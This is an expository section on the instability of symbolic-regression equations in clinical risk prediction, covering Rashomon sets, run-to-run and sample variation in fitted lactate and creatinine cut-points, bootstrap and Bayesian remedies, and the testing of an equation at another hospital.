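A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the existence of many near-best models to noise in the world, and medical data are noisy. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) explain in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that, for a given amount of data, no algorithm can identify the true formula above a certain noise level. Near that level, many formulas that describe the data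 in conflicting ways become about equally plausible, and they think this is the usual situation with real data.

Equally accurate formulas can also treat the same patient differently. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that formulas with similar overall error often err on different cases. Two formulas that each classify 90% of 1,000 patients correctly could disagree about as many as 200 of them.

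### Where the variation comes from

Random choices in the search are one reason the equation can change between runs. When Cox and colleagues ran PySR five times on one set of simulated nuclear collisions, R² ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, while a neural network stayed close to 0.97. In a harder task on the same collisions, PySR did better than plain linear regression in only one run out of five, so someone who ran it once could have concluded either that it was better than linear regression or that it was not.

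Averages can hide differences between runs. *UNIDE* (2026) describes a neural method for finding the equations that govern physical systems. Retraining part of it from five random starting points barely changed how many correct terms it found on average. But for one family of equations, with very noisy data, the share of systems it recovered exactly ranged from 0% to 88% across the five runs.

The equation also depends on which patients are in the sample. In the earlier example with four patients, any cut-point from 1.8 to 3.0 mmol/L made no errors. One more patient, who survives with a lactate of 2.7, would rule out every cut-point below 2.7. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, treats variation in the training data as a separate cause of arbitrary predictions. If six of ten equations from equally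 good samples flag a patient and four do not, that patient's treatment depends on which sample the developer happened to have.

Correlated measurements make the choice of variables unstable. Patients on vasopressors tend to have high lactates, so one search may select lactate and another vasopressor dose. The two equations may predict equally well until a hospital starts giving vasopressors earlier, and then only the equation that uses dose becomes inaccurate.

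Hospitals also differ in ways that can affect an equation. One may measure lactate in every patient and another only in patients who already look ill, so the same reading means something different in each. Deng and colleagues accept that differences between centres, missing data and coding habits can affect their cut-points, and that their method may reproduce such patterns without separating bias from physiology.

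### The spread in the gated models

Deng and colleagues repeated their search with ten random seeds. For several measurements, the table gives the median cut-point and the range that contains the middle half of the fitted values.

| Data | Measurement | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | 69.9 | 69.1 to 70.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.71 | 1.54 to 4.86 |
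| MIMIC-IV | Lactate, mmol/L | 4.72 | 2.23 to 5.31 |
| eICU | Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.32 | 0.98 to 1.67 |
| eICU | Lactate, mmol/L | 2.52 | 1.07 to 3.44 |
| eICU | Oxygen saturation, % | 76.0 | 75.7 to 76.6 |

The creatinine range in MIMIC-IV runs from a mildly raised level to severe kidney failure. A patient at 3 mg/dL is above at least a quarter of the fitted cut-points and below at least another quarter. The values are also unevenly spread, with a quarter between 1.54 and 1.71 and the next quarter between 1.71 and 4.86. There could be two clusters of cut-points, in which case a single median describes neither very well. For lactate, the model was described as an alarm for extreme cases because the median is 4.72, but at least a quarter of the values are 2.23 or lower.

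Arterial pressure looks far more stable, but only 11 of the 100 best formulas have a gate on it. Formulas from the same run often share ancestors and can inherit a constant from them. The 11 near-identical cut-points might therefore come from ten separate runs or from only one, and the median and range don't show which. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries don't show how often a gate appears, and they encourage users to check the counts their software records. Four of the 13 cut-points in their main table have no range.

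A stable cut-point can still be a bad one. In eICU, the cut-point for oxygen saturation has the narrowest range, but it falls at a level that is a medical emergency.

Some of the gap between the two lactate medians may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a difference between hospitals, because the interquartile ranges overlap from 2.23 to 3.44. The outcomes also differed, with high risk starting at a higher composite score in eICU. As Deng and colleagues print them, the best equations share only lactate. The MIMIC-IV equation also uses vasopressor use, and the eICU equation also uses the coma scale, oxygen saturation, creatinine and respiratory rate.

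Accuracy also varied across the ten splits. In the eICU comparison with EBM, the gated equations' AUROC averaged 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.294, so some equations must have ranked patients better than chance and others clearly backwards.

### Rerunning the search

The simplest remedy is to run the search many times and prefer a form that recurs often. Cox and colleagues did this with their 25 runs, but only to choose among equations of similar accuracy and size. Recurrence on one dataset shows that the search is repeatable, but data from other patients might still give a different formula. A search with a systematic fault will also repeat that fault in every run.

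PySR's default selection rule can never choose a constant, because the score described earlier compares each formula with a shorter one, and no formula is shorter than a constant. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated 12 datasets in which the outcome was always 31 plus random noise, so the right formula was a constant. PySR chose a more complicated formula every time, even with 1,000 points and very little noise. A hospital that used this rule on measurements unrelated to the outcome would still get an equation linking them to it.

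The bootstrap tests how much the equation depends on the sample. The analyst draws 1,000 patients at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and about 37% not at all. The analyst then runs the whole search on this new sample and repeats the process, say, 200 times. If 120 of the 200 formulas have a gate on lactate, the gate's frequency is 60%. If 95% of those 120 cut-points lie between 1.8 and 4.9 mmol/L, that range is a rough interval for the cut-point. The interval describes only the runs in which the gate appeared, so it should be read together with the frequency. Refitting only the constants of one formula would be quicker, but it would leave out the uncertainty about the formula itself.

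*Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), describes one study that works this way. Manzi and Vasile searched for equations of motion in space, grouped the forms that recurred across bootstrap samples, and plotted the constants of each form as histograms, leaving the reader to judge the spread by eye. A fuller version would take little time for the gated models. Deng and colleagues report about 6.6 seconds per run on MIMIC-IV at the smaller of their search budgets, so 200 runs would take about 22 minutes.

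A likelihood profile measures only how precisely the data locate a constant if the equation's form is right. The analyst fixes the cut-point at 2.0, refits the other constants, records the error, and repeats this at 2.1, 2.2 and so on. The resulting interval contains every cut-point whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. With 500 of the invented patients from the start of this section, the interval would contain both 2.0 and 3.0. It might have no upper or lower limit, because a straight line fits these patients too. De Franca and Kronberger, who brought the technique to symbolic regression, treat an unlimited interval as a warning about the model.

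Such checks are rare. Of the 18 papers that Reuter and de Franca surveyed, only four calculated intervals of any kind.

### A distribution over formulas

Bayesian symbolic regression gives each formula a probability instead of choosing a winner. The probability is proportional to e^(−L), where

L = ½[(k + 1) ln N − 2 ln(likelihood)] − ln(prior).

The likelihood measures how well the formula fits with its best constants, k is the number of constants, N is the number of cases, and the prior is the formula's probability before anyone sees the data. L is a description length, which the exhaustive method minimises. The methods differ in how they treat the runners-up.

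Suppose a search finds three formulas for the risk of death, with L equal to 100, 100.5 and 102, and ignores all others because their L is much higher:

| Formula | L | Probability | Predicted risk for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on lactate | 100 | 57% | 30% |
| Straight line in lactate | 100.5 | 35% | 18% |
| Gate on blood pressure | 102 | 8% | 12% |

An ordinary program would print the gate on lactate without showing that the probability of a lactate gate was close to 50%. Averaging the three formulas' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, gives this patient a risk of 24%. With a decision threshold of 20%, the hospital would treat the patient, although two of the three formulas put the risk below that threshold.

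The list of formulas is too long to score in full, so programs sample from it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program makes random changes to one formula and accepts each with a probability that depends on L. Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, gradually move a population of formulas towards the probable ones. Boussif and colleagues train a neural network to write formulas in proportion to their probability.

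The evidence is encouraging but comes from equations and test problems, not from clinical decisions. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program returned a constant for all 12 constant datasets. When the true equation was a straight line and the data were very noisy, it sometimes chose an equation that was too simple, which reduced accuracy only a little, while PySR overfitted badly. Reuter and de Franca report that Bomarito and Leser's method had lower errors on noisy data than three versions of genetic programming. Boussif and colleagues' averaged predictions were better than those of Bomarito and Leser's method in the noisiest of Boussif and colleagues' synthetic tests.

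The probabilities depend on the prior and the primitives. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's prior matches how often each operator appears in a collection of published formulas, which is weak evidence of how often the risk of death jumps at a particular lactate level. If the true relationship can't be built from the primitives, the probabilities still add up to 100%, even though every formula is wrong. Reuter and de Franca also ask how anyone can verify that the sampled distribution is close to the real one. They tried to replicate the experiments in two recent preprints by Roy and colleagues, corrected mismatches between the code and the papers, and found that the methods did not recover the known equations.

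*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that averaging over resampled datasets can make the predictions of a very broad class of methods insensitive to the random seed. Another drawback of averaging, though, is that a doctor can't read an average of 200 formulas. A hospital that wants one equation can use the distribution to find out how much stability it gives up by not averaging.

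### Taking the equation to another hospital

None of these methods can show how an equation performs in a hospital that contributed no data. Testing that requires applying the equation there unchanged, including the original means and standard deviations. Deng and colleagues call eICU an external validation cohort, but they fitted new equations to it, so they tested the method on a second database without testing the MIMIC-IV equation there.

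*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models used in intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their models on independent data. In those studies, AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on the independent data, which is more than the gap between many of the readable methods compared in the previous section. The review lists differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and ways of working as possible reasons.

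Error margins may not transfer to another hospital either. Conformal prediction, one of the methods in Reuter and de Franca's survey, sets a margin from the errors on patients who weren't used to fit the equation. With 247 such patients and a 95% target, the margin is the 236th smallest error. The 95% guarantee requires new patients to be interchangeable with those 247, and patients at another hospital usually aren't.

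After testing the unchanged equation, an analyst can rerun the search on the new hospital's data. If the old equation predicts well there but the new search gives a different lactate cut-point, the old equation's risk estimates may be usable but not its cut-point. A prospective study then has to show what happens when staff act on the equation. Deng and colleagues advise treating the cut-points as hypotheses until that is done.

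### Stability and shared meaning

Sanchez and Yu make stability the third of their five tiers of evidence for an interpretation method. Interpretations should stay similar across similar inputs and under reasonable changes to the data, and everyone who uses the result should understand it in the same way. Their example is "bias", which means a systematic error to a statistician and unfairness to a regulator. "Threshold" has the same problem here, because a data scientist may mean a gate's cut-point, a doctor a treatment target, and a hospital manager the risk at which an alarm sounds.

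A printed equation always gives the same patient the same answer, but a fresh sample of patients might have produced a different equation. Sanchez and Yu's main example, a method called iterative random forests, addresses this by resampling the data and keeping only the interactions between variables that recur. In the heart disease study mentioned earlier, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested. That is a small number, and Yu helped develop the method. Still, the same idea could be applied to a search with gates, by discarding any gate that appears in only a few resamples.

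### What to print beside the equation

A reviewer needs enough information to see how easily the equation could have been different. For a risk model with a gate on lactate, it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Searches run, and how the analyst chose | 200 bootstrap samples; most frequent form |
| How often each part appeared | Age 95%, lactate gate 60% |
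| Cut-point with its interval | 2.9 mmol/L (1.8 to 4.9) |
| Closest rival, and decisions it would change | Straight line in lactate; 70 of 1,000 patients |
| Unchanged equation at another hospital | AUROC 0.71, down from 0.78 |
| Cut-point after a new search there | 3.6 mmol/L |

A reviewer might reasonably let staff use this equation to help rank patients, after checking its calibration at the second hospital. But the reviewer should not allow the 2.9 mmol/L threshold into a treatment protocol, because four in ten of the searches found no lactate gate and its value varied widely in the rest. Whichever equation the hospital adopts, a doctor should look more closely at the 70 patients whose treatment depends on the choice of formula.
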